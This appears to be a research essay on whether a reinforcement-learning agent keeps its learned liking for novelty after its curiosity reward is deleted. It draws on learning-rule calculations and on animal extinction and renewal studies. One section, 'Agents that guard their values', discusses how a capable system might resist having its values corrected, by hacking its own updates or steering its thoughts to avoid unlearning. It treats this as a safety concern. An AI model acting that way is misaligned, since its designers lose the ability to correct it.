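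### A small price for useless novelty

To test whether the parcel agent still seeks novelty for its own sake, the programmers could offer it novelty that doesn't help with deliveries and attach a small penalty. For example, every building in its training could have cupboards with grey doors. The cupboards never contain parcels or shortcuts, but some hold a picture the agent hasn't seen before, and a label on the door shows whether the picture is new. Opening a cupboard reduces task reward by 0.05, and looking at a new picture on the second step of the visit earns the usual curiosity reward of 1. With the curiosity reward on, opening a cupboard with a new picture has a value of −0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85. After that reward is removed, the value is −0.05.

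The charge gives an agent that explores only for the task a reason to avoid the cupboards. Without it, looking would barely reduce the agent's reward, so whether it looked might be due to chance. The charge must also be small. If it were more than 0.9, even an agent with a curiosity reward would learn to avoid cupboards, and the test could not detect novelty-seeking.

Ordinary doors provide a second test. An unseen one may hide a shortcut, which is worth looking for with 50 deliveries left but not with one. As long as the agent knows how many deliveries remain, each thing it may have learned predicts a different pattern of choices:

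| What the agent has learned | Cupboard, new picture | Cupboard, familiar picture | New ordinary door, 50 deliveries left | New ordinary door, last delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to particular places | Ignores | Opens only a favourite | Ignores | Ignores |
| Value attached to newness | Opens | Ignores | Opens | Opens |
| Routine of opening every door | Opens | Opens | Opens | Opens |
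| Gathering information for the task | Ignores | Ignores | Opens | Ignores |

Real agents will be harder to classify. A routine might respond only to labels that mark something as new. It would then look like a value attached to newness, and the programmers would need something like the ceiling hatch to tell the two apart. An agent might also open cupboards because it has generalised too broadly from doors that do hide shortcuts, or because its choices are partly random.

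For this reason, they need a second agent that has the same design and task but has never had a curiosity reward. If both agents open cupboards with new pictures equally often, the deleted reward is probably not the reason they open them. If the agent that once had the reward opens more of them, and the gap is much smaller for familiar pictures, it has probably kept a liking for novelty. Branwen writes that an agent that has learned to explore optimally for reward "places zero intrinsic value on information", so on his account such an agent should open none of the cupboards.

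If task rewards are rare, the comparison agent may never learn to deliver parcels, and a difference between it and a competent agent would mean little. The programmers could instead train it on a recording of the first agent's experience with the curiosity rewards removed, much as Rentschler and Roberts trained their agents on recordings of random play. Both agents would then have seen the same evidence that the cupboards were useless.

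The programmers can also copy the agent on the day of the switch. They can freeze one copy's weights so that it stops learning, then offer it hundreds of cupboards to measure the liking as it was that day. Another copy can keep learning, so that each disappointing cupboard can lower its estimate. If the frozen copy keeps opening cupboards while the learning copy gives up after a few, the liking survived the switch but faded with later experience.

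## How the learned value of novelty fades, step by step

The number of disappointing cupboards it takes before the learning copy gives up depends on its learning rule. Under one standard rule, each disappointment removes a fixed share of the learned value. Under another equally standard rule, the agent can learn from every step and still prefer novelty indefinitely. The figures for the parcel agent are calculated from these rules, not measured, though published theorems cover some of the same material.

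### A fixed share at each encounter

Suppose the agent stores a single number w, the value of standing in a doorway with an unseen room ahead. With the curiosity reward on, w settles at 1. After the switch, the agent walks in and gets 0, so the prediction error is 0 − w (ignoring, as before, whatever happens after it enters the room). It corrects w by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate:

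w ← w + α(0 − w) = (1 − α)w

After n unrewarded rooms, (1 − α)ⁿ of the original value is left. If α is 0.1, w falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. It halves about every 6.6 rooms, and less than 10% remains after 22.

Here n is the number of new rooms the agent has entered rather than the number of days that have passed, so an agent that enters 22 new rooms in one morning loses most of its learned preference for novelty by the end of that morning.

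The closed door takes longer, because the agent never compares it with the missing reward directly. It compares the closed door with the doorway, and the doorway has to lose value first. If the agent updates each estimate once per visit, the share of the closed door's value that survives n rooms is

(1 − α)ⁿ + nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹

The first term is the doorway's own decay and the second is the delay. After one room the sum is still exactly 1.

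| Learning rate α | Doorway: rooms until half is left | Doorway: rooms until under 10% is left | Closed door: rooms until half is left | Closed door: rooms until under 10% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 17 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 168 | 388 |

The more steps a location is from the reward, the longer its learned value takes to fade. With α at 0.1, a location nine steps before the doorway needs about 97 passes to lose half its value. Many algorithms shorten this delay by passing each error back over several steps at once. Still, a programmer who checks only the agent's value estimate at the doorway of a new room could conclude that its preference for novelty has gone while it is still crossing the building to reach new rooms.

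The calculation also assumes that the missing reward lowers only the value the agent has learned for newness. Suppose the agent moved to a new building on the day of the switch, and its value for a doorway is the sum of two learned weights, one for "this is new" and one for "this is the second building". These start at 1 and 0. Each error changes both equally, so they end at 0.5 and −0.5. The sum is then 0, so there is no more error and learning stops. But half of the learned value of novelty remains, offset by the negative weight for the second building, and it will show in a third building. Animals often recover an extinguished response in a new place, perhaps for a similar reason. *The technical alignment problem* points out more generally that many value functions fit the same history of rewards but differ in situations the system hasn't met. Here, one such function makes new rooms worthless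 everywhere, and another makes them worthless only in the second building.

### Values that support one another

In these examples, nothing after the new room has any value, which is unrealistic because one new room often leads to another. Suppose every new room has an unopened door in its far wall. With the curiosity reward on, the agent expects an endless series of rewards, and the correct values are about 5.3 for the doorway and 4.7 for the closed door. After the reward is removed, the agent still has a reason to value the doorway, because it leads to a closed door, and the closed door, because it leads to a doorway. Since each estimate depends on the other, it might seem that both could stay high forever.

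Two states that lead to each other can't keep each other's values above zero indefinitely if the discount factor γ is below 1 and the agent keeps updating both. With no reward, each value must settle at γ times the value of the next state, or γ times the average if several states might follow. If M is the furthest any state's value is from zero, the values that follow it are also within M of zero, so M can be at most γM. With γ at 0.9, M can be at most 0.9M, so it must be 0. The same reasoning applies to loops of any length.

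The loop makes the learned value fade much more slowly. With α at 0.1, the closed door takes 72 rooms to lose half its value, compared with 17 when the new room was a dead end. With γ at 0.99, it would take roughly ten times as many rooms, because each estimate then passes on 99% of the other. So an agent trained to give heavy weight to distant rewards, in a world with many more things to discover, is slow to unlearn novelty-seeking even when it updates its estimates after every disappointing room.

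If γ were exactly 1, the argument would fail. The two estimates could both stay at 5, because they would match and the agent would never find an error to correct. Designers use a γ of 1 for tasks that end, such as board games, but the end of the game has a fixed value of 0, which gradually lowers the values of the positions before it.

### Choosing by value

What happens to the agent's behaviour depends on how it turns values into choices. Suppose it compares the value of an unopened door with that of a familiar one, which is 0, and picks the better one more often. A common formula for this is the softmax, which here gives the new door a probability of

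1 / (1 + e^(−v/τ))

where v is the new door's value and τ sets how random the choices are. With τ at 0.65 and v at 0.9, the agent picks the new door 80% of the time, as it did on the day of the switch. If new rooms are dead ends and α is 0.1, the figure falls to 66% after 17 new rooms and 53% after 38, and approaches 50%.

The agent ends up indifferent to novelty. It still enters half of the new rooms it could enter, because the familiar ones are no better. The number of new rooms it enters drops by about three-eighths and then levels off. A comparison agent without a history of curiosity would explore just as much.

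An agent that always takes the option with the highest value behaves differently. The value left after n rooms becomes tiny but stays above 0, so if the familiar door is worth exactly 0, the agent still picks the new one every time. The penalty of 0.05 for opening a cupboard changes this, because the agent's estimate for opening a cupboard with a new picture starts at 0.85 and sinks towards −0.05. The estimate drops below 0 after the 45th cupboard, and the agent stops opening them.

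### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions without working them out from stored values. The agent keeps a number θ for each action, which expresses how strongly it leans towards that action, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. It also keeps a *baseline* b, usually a running average of the reward it has been getting. If π is its probability of choosing the new door and R the reward it then receives, θ for the new door changes by

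α(R − b)(1 − π) after choosing the new door
−α(R − b)π after choosing the familiar one

An action that pays better than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that pays worse becomes less likely.

We can apply this to the parcel agent by treating entering a room as a single action. On the day of the switch, π and the average reward are both 0.8. Every choice afterwards earns 0, which is below that average, so each update makes the agent less likely to repeat the choice it just made. Choosing a new door lowers the θ for new doors by 0.16α, and choosing a familiar door raises it by 0.64α. In 100 choices, the agent picks about 80 new doors and 20 familiar ones. The total change is 80 × (−0.16α) + 20 × 0.64α = 0, so on average the preference stays at 80%. The average reward soon reaches 0 as well, and θ then stops changing.

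This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) prove that the expected update is zero whenever all the actions an agent still takes give the same reward. They were studying agents stuck on a bad choice, but the theorem also covers every policy the parcel agent could have once curiosity is off and no door gives a reward. The agent can therefore keep seeking novelty without expecting anything good behind the door, and further experience of unrewarded novelty doesn't remove this tendency.

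The same effect occurs in language models, not just in tiny examples. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) examines models trained on rewards for their answers to prompts. When the rewards for a given prompt hardly vary, the expected update from that prompt is close to zero, whether the average reward is high or low. The same holds for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. Optimisers that rescale updates don't solve the problem, because prompts with varied rewards still dominate the total update. If developers removed a bonus for novel answers, training on prompts where every answer now earned the same reward would do almost nothing to make the answers less novel. Training on other prompts could still make them less novel, since it changes the same weights.

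### What a small charge does

The preference starts to fall once novelty brings a penalty or the alternative brings a reward. For two actions, the average change in θ is α times the difference in reward times π(1 − π), where π is the probability of choosing novelty. π(1 − π) is 0.25 when π is 0.5, 0.16 when it is 0.8 and 0.0099 when it is 0.99. The correction is therefore about 25 times weaker for an agent that picks novelty 99% of the time than for one that picks it half the time, because the first agent rarely tries the alternative and has few chances to learn that it is better.

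Suppose a policy-gradient agent passes the grey cupboards with a learning rate α of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05 for opening one. If it starts with an 80% chance of opening a cupboard, it needs about 650 choices to fall to 50%. If it starts at 99%, it needs about 10,800. The agent that always chose the highest value stopped after 45 cupboards, though the comparison is rough because the learning rate means something slightly different in the two methods. A larger difference in reward speeds up the decline in proportion. If walking past earned 1 more than opening the cupboard, the policy-gradient agent would need about 33 choices from 80% and 540 from 99%.

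Garg and colleagues call the problem saturation. They write that it arises when the environment changes suddenly after a policy has settled, and when developers train an agent on one task before moving it to another. Deleting a curiosity reward resembles both. The standard update needs a lot of experience to recover, and random noise in the rewards doesn't help, because the updates also vary little when the policy is near an extreme.

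Their remedy changes only the θ of the action the agent took, by α(R − b), without the factors that shrink near the extremes. In one of their examples, an agent always picks the first of three actions, which gives a reward of 0 plus noise, while the third gives 1. The standard rule's update is exactly zero in this case, but under their rule noise moves θ up and down until the agent happens to try something else. They also prove that setting the baseline b too high pushes the agent towards more even choices. An agent that has just lost its curiosity reward has such a baseline, since it still expects the old average. For the parcel agent, if b starts at 0.8 and shrinks by a tenth with each choice, the 80% preference drops to about 72% before the effect ends, so most of the preference remains.

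Some language-model training methods compare the answers in a group and divide their rewards by how much those rewards vary, which makes small differences count for more. *GradAlign* (2026) points out that, for a pair of answers, this discards the size of the difference in reward and keeps only which answer did better. A penalty of 0.05 would then produce as large an update as a penalty of 1. But a pair with identical rewards still produces no update, and if an agent chooses novelty 99% of the time, only about 2% of pairs will include one answer that chooses novelty and one that doesn't.

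The policy's preference for novelty may even grow for a while after the switch. Agents with both a value function and a policy, such as those of Pathak and colleagues, often judge an action by the value of the situation it leads to. At first, the parcel agent still puts a value of 1 on the new doorway. Opening a new door therefore looks better than opening a familiar one, and the agent strengthens its preference for new doors although neither action is rewarded. This continues until the value function has learned that new doorways no longer lead to reward. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both parts and new rooms that are dead ends, the preference climbs from 80% to about 85% and stays there. In this kind of agent, a test of the value function would show that the liking for novelty had faded, even though the agent chose new doors more often than before.

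### Paying the agent to be unpredictable

Designers often add an *entropy bonus* to keep a policy from becoming too rigid. Unlike a curiosity reward, it rewards the agent for spreading its choices, whether or not they are novel. When all doors give the same reward, only the bonus acts on the policy, and it moves the preference for novelty towards 50%. With a bonus of 0.05 per unit of entropy and α at 0.1, the preference falls from 80% to 60% in about 590 choices, and from 99% to 60% in about 3,500. So a policy-gradient agent does lose its preference for novelty if its designers leave this bonus on.

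The entropy bonus also keeps every action's probability from sinking to zero in the long run, as *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves. This helps the agent find out that the familiar option has become better, but it also means that some pointless exploring never ends. With the bonus at 0.05 and a penalty of 0.05 for opening a cupboard, the agent settles at opening 27% of them. The entropy bonus sustains this exploring, not leftover novelty-seeking, so an agent that never had a curiosity reward would settle at the same 27%. Garg and colleagues also point out that such bonuses change which policy is best.

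### Lessons the agent never gets

All these rates assume that the agent learns from unrewarded novelty. An agent doesn't if its weights are frozen or it no longer encounters anything new. Programmers worried about a curious agent might accidentally preserve the value they want it to lose by keeping it in familiar surroundings after removing the curiosity reward. If they penalized it for entering new rooms, it might learn to avoid the penalty but still value the novelty inside as much as before.

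Learned value can grow instead of fading if the agent experiences only some of the steps. Suppose the agent uses one weight, w, to value both a closed door at w and the doorway at 2w. It opens doors but never walks in, perhaps because a guard always calls it back, and it learns nothing from the return. Opening a door brings no reward, so with γ at 0.9, the prediction error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. If α is 0.1, w grows by 8% with every door, even though the world contains no reward. If the agent also walks in and finds nothing, it corrects 2w towards 0, which more than cancels the growth. Textbooks use versions of this example to show that learning can fail when an agent generalises but samples only some of the steps. The example doesn't contradict the proof that only zero is consistent, because that proof assumed that the agent keeps updating every state.

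Old records can also keep the value up. Many agents store their experiences, each with its reward, and train on random samples from the store. Deleting the curiosity term from the reward rule doesn't change the stored rewards, so records from before the switch still show a reward of 1 for every new room. If 70% of the stored visits are old, w settles at 0.7 rather than 0, and it falls only as fast as new records replace old ones. Programmers can avoid this by recalculating the stored rewards.

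### Zero reward and no verdict in Byrnes's design

Byrnes's hypothetical system learns values in an unusual way, and it isn't obvious what switching curiosity off would mean in it. The learning part estimates how good the current thought or plan is. The hand-written steering part then either overrides that estimate with a value of its own, for instance when the body is in pain, or defers by accepting the estimate as the answer. After an override, the learning part corrects its estimate towards the steering part's value. In Byrnes's example of walking upstairs to fetch a sweater, nothing good has happened yet on the stairs, so the steering part has no value of its own to supply and defers to the estimate that the trip is worthwhile, until the sweater is on and it overrides the estimate.

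Suppose the system's guess on entering a new room is 0.9, because curiosity used to override with high verdicts in new rooms. Its programmers might switch curiosity off by making the steering part override with a verdict of 0 in every new room. The guess is then wrong by 0.9 at first, and it fades as the parcel agent's value did. With a learning rate of 0.1, it falls below 0.09 after 22 rooms.

Alternatively, they might remove the override. The steering part would then have no value of its own for new rooms, so it would return the system's prediction unchanged. If the system predicts 0.9, the steering part returns 0.9 and the error is 0. As long as nothing else about the situation changes, the prediction will still be 0.9 after 22 rooms or 22,000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a missing reward is a reward of 0, so this difference doesn't arise.

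Byrnes doesn't specify which he means. According to *The technical alignment problem*, the reward function controls when and how the override happens. Read literally, this suggests that deleting the curiosity code would remove an occasion for the override, and that programmers who wanted the value to fade would have to write the verdict of 0 themselves, a step they could easily overlook.

The guess wouldn't necessarily stay the same under deferral, because situations change. When the system leaves the new room and turns to something else, it makes a new guess and uses it to correct the earlier one. Over many repetitions, the value of a new room therefore drifts towards whatever verdict usually comes next. If that verdict is the reward for delivering a parcel, and the same reward follows familiar rooms, new rooms still have value, but only as much as familiar ones, so the preference disappears.

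Two features of Byrnes's account limit this correction. He thinks that the brain sometimes pauses learning when one thought gives way to an unrelated one. If a phone alarm reminds someone doing maths homework of an appointment, the thought of the appointment is no evidence about whether taking the square root was a good idea. A detour into a new room might also escape correction if it ended with a call back to work. His simplified model also leaves out discounting. The proof about loops needs γ below 1, so without discounting, a chain of new rooms that never reached an override could keep its value indefinitely.

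On the other hand, a steering part can include a rule for stopping a response. In Byrnes's account of digestion, the brainstem stops producing enzymes if it has done so for a long time without food arriving. He explains a case of exposure therapy similarly. A student with a fear of heights stood terrified at the top of a ladder for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly left him. Byrnes suggests that a built-in circuit had overridden it. Programmers could write a similar rule to end an interest in novelty that leads to nothing. Byrnes presents his model as a hypothesis about the brain and says he has no conclusive evidence for it.

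Byrnes also suggests a way to remove the learned value without waiting for it to fade. A system could keep a separate value estimate for each built-in drive and combine them with a simple hand-written formula, such as a weighted average. If the programmers set the weight of curiosity to 0, the combined value of a plan changes at once, and the agent doesn't first have to explore rooms and find them unrewarding. For the parcel agent, this would mean storing 0.9 for curiosity and perhaps 0.3 for shortcuts separately, then ignoring the first number. Byrnes notes that the idea would work in any agent that has both a value function and a policy. It wouldn't change the policy, though, so an agent that acted directly on its policy would keep making pointless detours. An agent that checked each plan against its value function would start rejecting those detours immediately, even if its policy kept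 proposing them.

### Agents that guard their values

The parcel agent can't intervene in its own learning. A more capable system might, and it would have the same motive as the imagined AI that refuses to stop wanting titanium cubes. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes expects this resistance from systems with goals about the future state of the world, except for an agent that wants its designers to be able to correct it. He also thinks that wanting something usually leads to wanting to go on wanting it. An agent that continues to want novelty will mainly continue to seek it, and an agent that likes novelty already approves of that.

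After the switch, each new room such an agent entered would weaken its liking for new rooms. It could preserve that liking by avoiding them, but then it would get no novelty. To have both, it would need to enter new rooms without learning from the disappointment. Byrnes describes two ways a system might do this. It could hack its own software to change the learned values or the updates. Or it could steer its thoughts, since in his account the credit or blame for an outcome goes largely to whatever thought is active at the time. For example, a system that entered each dull room thinking about how badly built that particular room was might learn to dislike bad buildings and keep its taste for novelty.

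Neither would be worth the effort for an agent whose other goals outweighed its preference for novelty. The danger is greatest when novelty is the agent's strongest goal, which is most likely soon after a long period of rewarding novelty.

Byrnes describes the general problem as a handoff between two kinds of safety. Early in training, a system may have bad goals, but it is too incompetent to protect them. Later it could protect them, and the hope is that by then it endorses being corrected. He doesn't think it is realistic to make interference impossible for a highly intelligent system. The curiosity reward makes this handoff harder, because the argument for having the reward is that the system needs it until it is fairly intelligent. The programmers would have to switch it off early enough for the learned value to fade before the system can interfere, and the fading could be slow. At a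 learning rate of 0.01, the closed door keeps more than a tenth of its value for 387 new rooms, while the system keeps learning other things.

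## Extinction in animals, and why extinguished behaviour returns

Psychologists have been taking rewards away from trained animals for about a century. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* describes the basic experiment. A rat learns to run down a straight alley to reach food at the far end. The researchers then stop putting food there but keep returning the rat to the alley, and its running declines. Both the procedure and the decline are called extinction.

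*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (Bouton, Maren and McNally, 2020) reviews the field and concludes that extinction does not depend much on erasing the original learning. The animal mostly learns something new that suppresses the old behaviour, and this new learning takes effect mainly in the place where the animal acquired it. The decay formula for the parcel agent therefore doesn't describe the rat. Under that formula, each empty run would remove a fixed share of the alley's value, and a fully extinguished rat would be no different from one that had never found food there.

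The rat's situation differs from the parcel agent's in one respect. The rat stops getting food, which it would still find rewarding when hungry, whereas the agent still reaches new rooms but gets no reward for them. This difference doesn't affect an agent that learns only from the reward number, because in both cases it gets 0 where it expected 1. Extinction experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to such an agent if it learns roughly as animals do.

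### Four ways back

An extinguished behaviour may return simply because time has passed. Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome by following it with meat powder, then extinguished the response by leaving the powder out. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) recounts that the dogs salivated at the metronome again after a break of minutes to hours. This is called spontaneous recovery. It is stronger after a longer break and weaker each time researchers repeat the extinction, but rats have shown it even after more than a hundred rounds. Anselme and Güntürkün compare it to bumblebees and pumas revisiting feeding sites they have emptied. Flowers refill with nectar, so an animal that never returned to an emptied site would go hungry.

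The parcel agent would not show this effect, because its stored values would be the same if its programmers shut it down for a week and then restarted it.

A change of place can also bring back the behaviour. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained 32 hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. A press earned a pellet only after an unpredictable interval, 30 seconds on average. The team used two kinds of box, with different smells, wall patterns and flooring. After five daily half-hour sessions, the pellets stopped. Half of the rats then had four sessions without pellets in the box where they had learned to press, and the other half had four in the other kind. Finally, each rat spent ten minutes in each kind of box, still without pellets.

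Rats that had stopped pressing in the second box pressed more than ten times as much when they returned to the first. Rats that had stopped pressing in the first box pressed 67% more in the second. All 32 rats pressed more outside the box where they had gone through extinction. In another experiment, 16 rats learned in one box, went through extinction in a second and were tested in a third. Fifteen of them pressed more in the third box than in the second.

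Psychologists call this renewal. The 67% increase is the most relevant figure for a deleted curiosity reward, because programmers would probably delete the reward in the training environment and then use the system somewhere else. Extra extinction sessions did not prevent the increase. Bouton and colleagues gave one group of rats 12 sessions without pellets and another group 4. The 12-session group pressed less overall, but 14 of its 16 rats still pressed more in the other box, compared with 13 of 16 in the 4-session group.

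The team tested whether the original box revived the pressing only because it reminded the rats of food. For every extinction session in the other box, some rats had four extra sessions in the original box with the lever withdrawn. These rats had plenty of time to learn that the original box no longer contained food, yet they resumed pressing there about as much as the others.

Other laboratories have had mixed results with the design in which training and extinction happen in the same place. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats learned that a cue signalled a reward. After extinction, they visited the reward port less in a new place than in the old one, the opposite of renewal. But in *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, rats that had learned an avoidance response made it more often outside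 the place of extinction than inside it (an average of 4.3 times against 3.2), and the size of the effect did not differ reliably between designs.

Extinguished behaviour can also return when the animal is given the reward without having to work for it, which psychologists call reinstatement. In an experiment that Anselme and Güntürkün describe, rats learned to work for injections of cocaine and then went through extinction. A single injection started them working again. Reinstatement is strongest in the place where the animal was trained and mostly absent elsewhere. An agent whose curiosity reward has been removed doesn't receive it again unless someone restarts its training with an old settings file that still includes the reward.

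Finally, animals often relearn an extinguished behaviour faster than they first learned it. The decay formula doesn't predict this. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that values a new doorway at 0 needs 22 rewarded rooms to raise the value above 0.9, whether or not it had a curiosity reward before. If the old learning survives, far fewer rooms should be enough. Bouton and colleagues point out that relapses outside the laboratory usually bring back the reward too. A smoker who lights a cigarette in a place where they used to smoke gets the nicotine, so a brief renewal can become a full return of the habit.

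Recovery is generally incomplete, so extinction may erase some of the original learning. Even so, Anselme and Güntürkün report that 19% to 62% of patients who benefit from exposure therapy, which works by extinction, later relapse into fear when they encounter what they were afraid of.

### How a place can protect old learning

Even a simple error-correcting learner can keep some of what it learned after extinction. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) developed mathematical models of why fear returns after exposure therapy. In these models, the surroundings where extinction takes place become a safety signal, which stops the learner from fully erasing the threat association. The parcel agent's weight of −0.5 for the second building similarly preserved half the value it had learned for newness.

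For the parcel agent, this protection wears off if it also visits familiar rooms in the second building. It predicts a reward of −0.5 in those rooms and gets 0, so the building's weight rises back towards 0. The agent then predicts a positive reward for new rooms again, enters them and gets less than it predicted, and the weights settle at 0.25 for newness and −0.25 for the building. Each such round halves the remaining weight on newness.

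Animals may not work like this. Bouton and colleagues note that several experiments looked for signs that the place where extinction happened had become a simple safety signal, and found none. The results fit better with the idea that the place changes what the cue means, and the animal learns "in this box, the tone is not followed by food". Time spent in the box without the tone would then do little to weaken that lesson, and the old learning would stay protected for longer.

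The timing of the move may also affect renewal. Anselme and Güntürkün describe an experiment in which pigeons learned about several cues. Renewal was strongest for cues whose extinction began close to a change of surroundings, and absent when the two were far apart. If the same holds for artificial agents, programmers should avoid deleting the curiosity reward on the day they move the agent to a new building, because it may learn that novelty goes unrewarded only there. Bouton's results suggest that this precaution would not be enough, since some of his rats had extinction in their original box and still pressed more in the other one.

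### Rewards that come only now and then

Animals that were rewarded only some of the time keep responding longer after the reward stops than animals that were rewarded every time. This partial-reinforcement effect appears even when both groups responded equally often before extinction.

The decay formula wrongly predicts that, once rewards stop, behaviour that was always rewarded will last longer than behaviour that was rewarded only sometimes. Suppose one kind of door has always led to a reward of 1, and another has done so on one visit in five, so the agent values them at 1 and 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first value takes 29 unrewarded rooms to fall below 0.05, and the second takes 14.

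One explanation for the effect is that the partly rewarded animal is slower to notice the change. If an agent has earned a reward in every new room, the first unrewarded room is enough to show that something is different. But if it earned a reward in only one room out of five, it has already been through many unrewarded stretches, and the chance of such a run under the old conditions drops below 5% only after 14 unrewarded rooms in a row. Another explanation is that animals on partial reward learn to tolerate disappointment.

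Some curiosity rewards resemble this kind of schedule. If the doors were unmarked and the agent couldn't tell which rooms were new, most of its attempts would earn nothing. The count bonus also shrinks as a room becomes familiar, so an agent that kept returning to the same room during training would have done so for a long time with almost no reward, and removing the remainder would hardly affect its behaviour.

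The parcel agent as it stands is on continuous reward, not a partial schedule, because its record tells it which rooms are new and every new room earns a reward of 1. It has never entered a new room and gone unrewarded. A count bonus also shrinks predictably. An agent can learn that familiar rooms earn little and unseen rooms earn the full amount, and it will then be just as surprised when an unseen room earns nothing. A reward for forecasting errors comes closer to a partial schedule, because its size depends on how badly the agent's model happens to predict.

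When the same animal works under two signalled conditions, one with frequent rewards and one with rare ones, its behaviour usually lasts longer after rewards stop in the condition where they were frequent. An agent that alternates between unexplored floors and routine deliveries is in a similar position. So the experiments on partial reward don't give a firm reason to expect novelty-seeking to be unusually persistent.

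### Rewarding animals for variety

The closest behavioural equivalent to removing a curiosity reward is to reward animals for varying what they do, then stop the reward, because a rat that is just pressing a lever isn't looking for anything new. Allen Neuringer, Nate Kornell and Matt Olufs studied this in 2001. Neuringer treats variability as a scale from repetition to randomness. At the random end, an animal's next response doesn't depend on its earlier ones.

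Extinction makes behaviour more varied even in animals that were never rewarded for variability. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, the rats faced a row of levers, and in one experiment only presses on the middle lever earned food. When the food stopped, their presses spread out along the row. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* cites a finding that unlikely responses increased during extinction, but that increase doesn't by itself show that a learned preference for variety persisted after its reward stopped.

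To separate the two effects, researchers compare animals rewarded for varying their behaviour with a *yoked* group, which gets the same rewards at the same times whether or not its behaviour varies. If the first group stays more varied than the yoked group in extinction, some of its training has probably lasted. If both groups become equally varied, the earlier reward for variety doesn't explain the variation.

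*A Critical Review* argues that even that result would be hard to interpret. A rule that rewards only uncommon responses leaves the animal's most common responses unrewarded, so they weaken. Rarer responses replace them, earn the reward, become common and weaken in turn. This cycle keeps the animal's behaviour changing even if the animal never learned to vary it. A yoked group does not go through the cycle, so a difference between the groups does not establish that the animals learned to vary their behaviour.

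The count bonus could produce the same cycle in an artificial agent. Each room loses its reward as the agent keeps visiting it, and the agent moves on to one it has visited less. An agent that had learned only the values of particular rooms would look curious while the bonus lasted. Removing the bonus would end the cycle, and the agent would not value newness afterwards because it had never learned to.

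When researchers returned the rats with the row of levers to their original training context without food, those that had earned food only at the middle lever briefly resumed their old rate and pattern of pressing. In another experiment, presses on any lever could earn food, and each rat had developed its own way of spreading them. These rats also resumed pressing for a while, but their pattern matched the earlier one only moderately at best. Learned variety may therefore return less exactly than a learned preference, though neither experiment required the rats to vary their presses.

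Delaying the reward, feeding the animals beforehand or giving them free food changes how often they respond, but some evidence suggests it has little effect on how varied their responses are.

None of these animals encountered anything new by varying their presses, so the results may apply more to a policy that varies its actions than to one that seeks unfamiliar things. They do suggest that programmers could mistake a burst of exploration in the first days without a curiosity reward for persistent novelty-seeking. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that losing a reward normally makes an animal try harder, try later or try something else. An artificial agent can do something similar, since the policy-gradient agents of Garg and colleagues spread their choices more evenly when they get less reward than they expect. The burst could therefore be a reaction to the loss, which an agent that had lost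 some other reward would show as well.

### An agent that infers a new situation

Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007) point out in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* that standard reinforcement learning can't produce renewal because it treats extinction as unlearning. Their model keeps the usual prediction error but adds a process that sorts experiences into situations, each with its own value.

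In *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) explain how an agent sorts its experiences into situations. The agent describes each experience by the place, the cue, the reward it received and the time since its last reward, then compares this description with a typical example of each situation it knows. If one example is close enough, the agent updates the value of that situation. Otherwise, it creates a new situation with a value of 0. It does this more readily after repeatedly receiving less reward than it expected.

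Suppose the parcel agent learned this way. After its curiosity reward is removed, each new room yields less reward than the agent predicted, and it soon classifies new rooms as a new situation in which novelty earns nothing. Further shortfalls then lower only the new situation's value, while the old situation's value stays at the level it had already reached. If the agent later enters surroundings that resemble those of its rewarded training, it may classify them as the old situation and immediately resume its search for new rooms.

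The agent treats a building unlike any it has seen as another new situation and starts again from 0, so its old liking for novelty doesn't return. The rats, however, pressed more in a third box, which the model doesn't predict. Gershman and colleagues say that giving new situations a starting value above 0 would fix this fairly easily. An artificial agent's starting value depends on how it generalises. A neural network doesn't normally start from 0 in an unfamiliar place, because it computes the value with the same weights it uses everywhere else.

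### An agent that infers a hidden cause

Gershman and colleagues propose a model of their own in which the animal assumes that each experience has a single hidden cause, such as "training is on" or "training is over". It never sees the causes, so it has to group its experiences and guess which group the next one belongs to. Before looking at the details, it gives a group a probability in proportion to its size. After t experiences, a group with N members has a probability of

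N / (t + c)

and a completely new cause has a probability of c / (t + c). The number c sets how readily the animal believes in new causes, and Gershman and colleagues usually set it at 0.1. The animal then adjusts these probabilities by how well the place and the cue match each group, and predicts reward from the groups that remain likely.

Suppose the parcel agent enters 20 new rooms in one building and earns a reward of 1 in each. It then enters 50 new rooms in a second building and earns nothing. Because the place and the reward changed together, the model gives two separate causes a much higher probability than a single shared one. The table shows the reward the agent would then expect from its next new room under this model and under the other two accounts.

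| Where the next new room is | One value that decays (learning rate 0.1) | Redish and colleagues | Gershman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second building | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.04 |
| First building | Near 0 | Near 1 | 0.91 |
| A third building | Near 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

In the third building, the agent can't tell which cause is active. The unrewarded group is larger, which makes it more likely, but its 50 rooms also associate it more strongly with the second building, which makes it less likely in the third. These two effects nearly cancel out, so more extinction hardly helps. If the agent entered 150 unrewarded rooms instead of 50, its expectation in the third building would fall only from 0.46 to 0.44. Bouton's team found something similar in rats when they tripled the extinction sessions.

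The prediction is quite different if the programmers delete the reward and leave the agent where it is. Only the reward then changes, and with the same settings the model assigns the highest probability to a single cause for all 70 rooms. The agent's expectation of reward in a new room becomes roughly the average over those rooms, which is 0.29 after 20 rewarded and 50 unrewarded ones. It would expect about the same in another building, so little novelty-seeking would return there.

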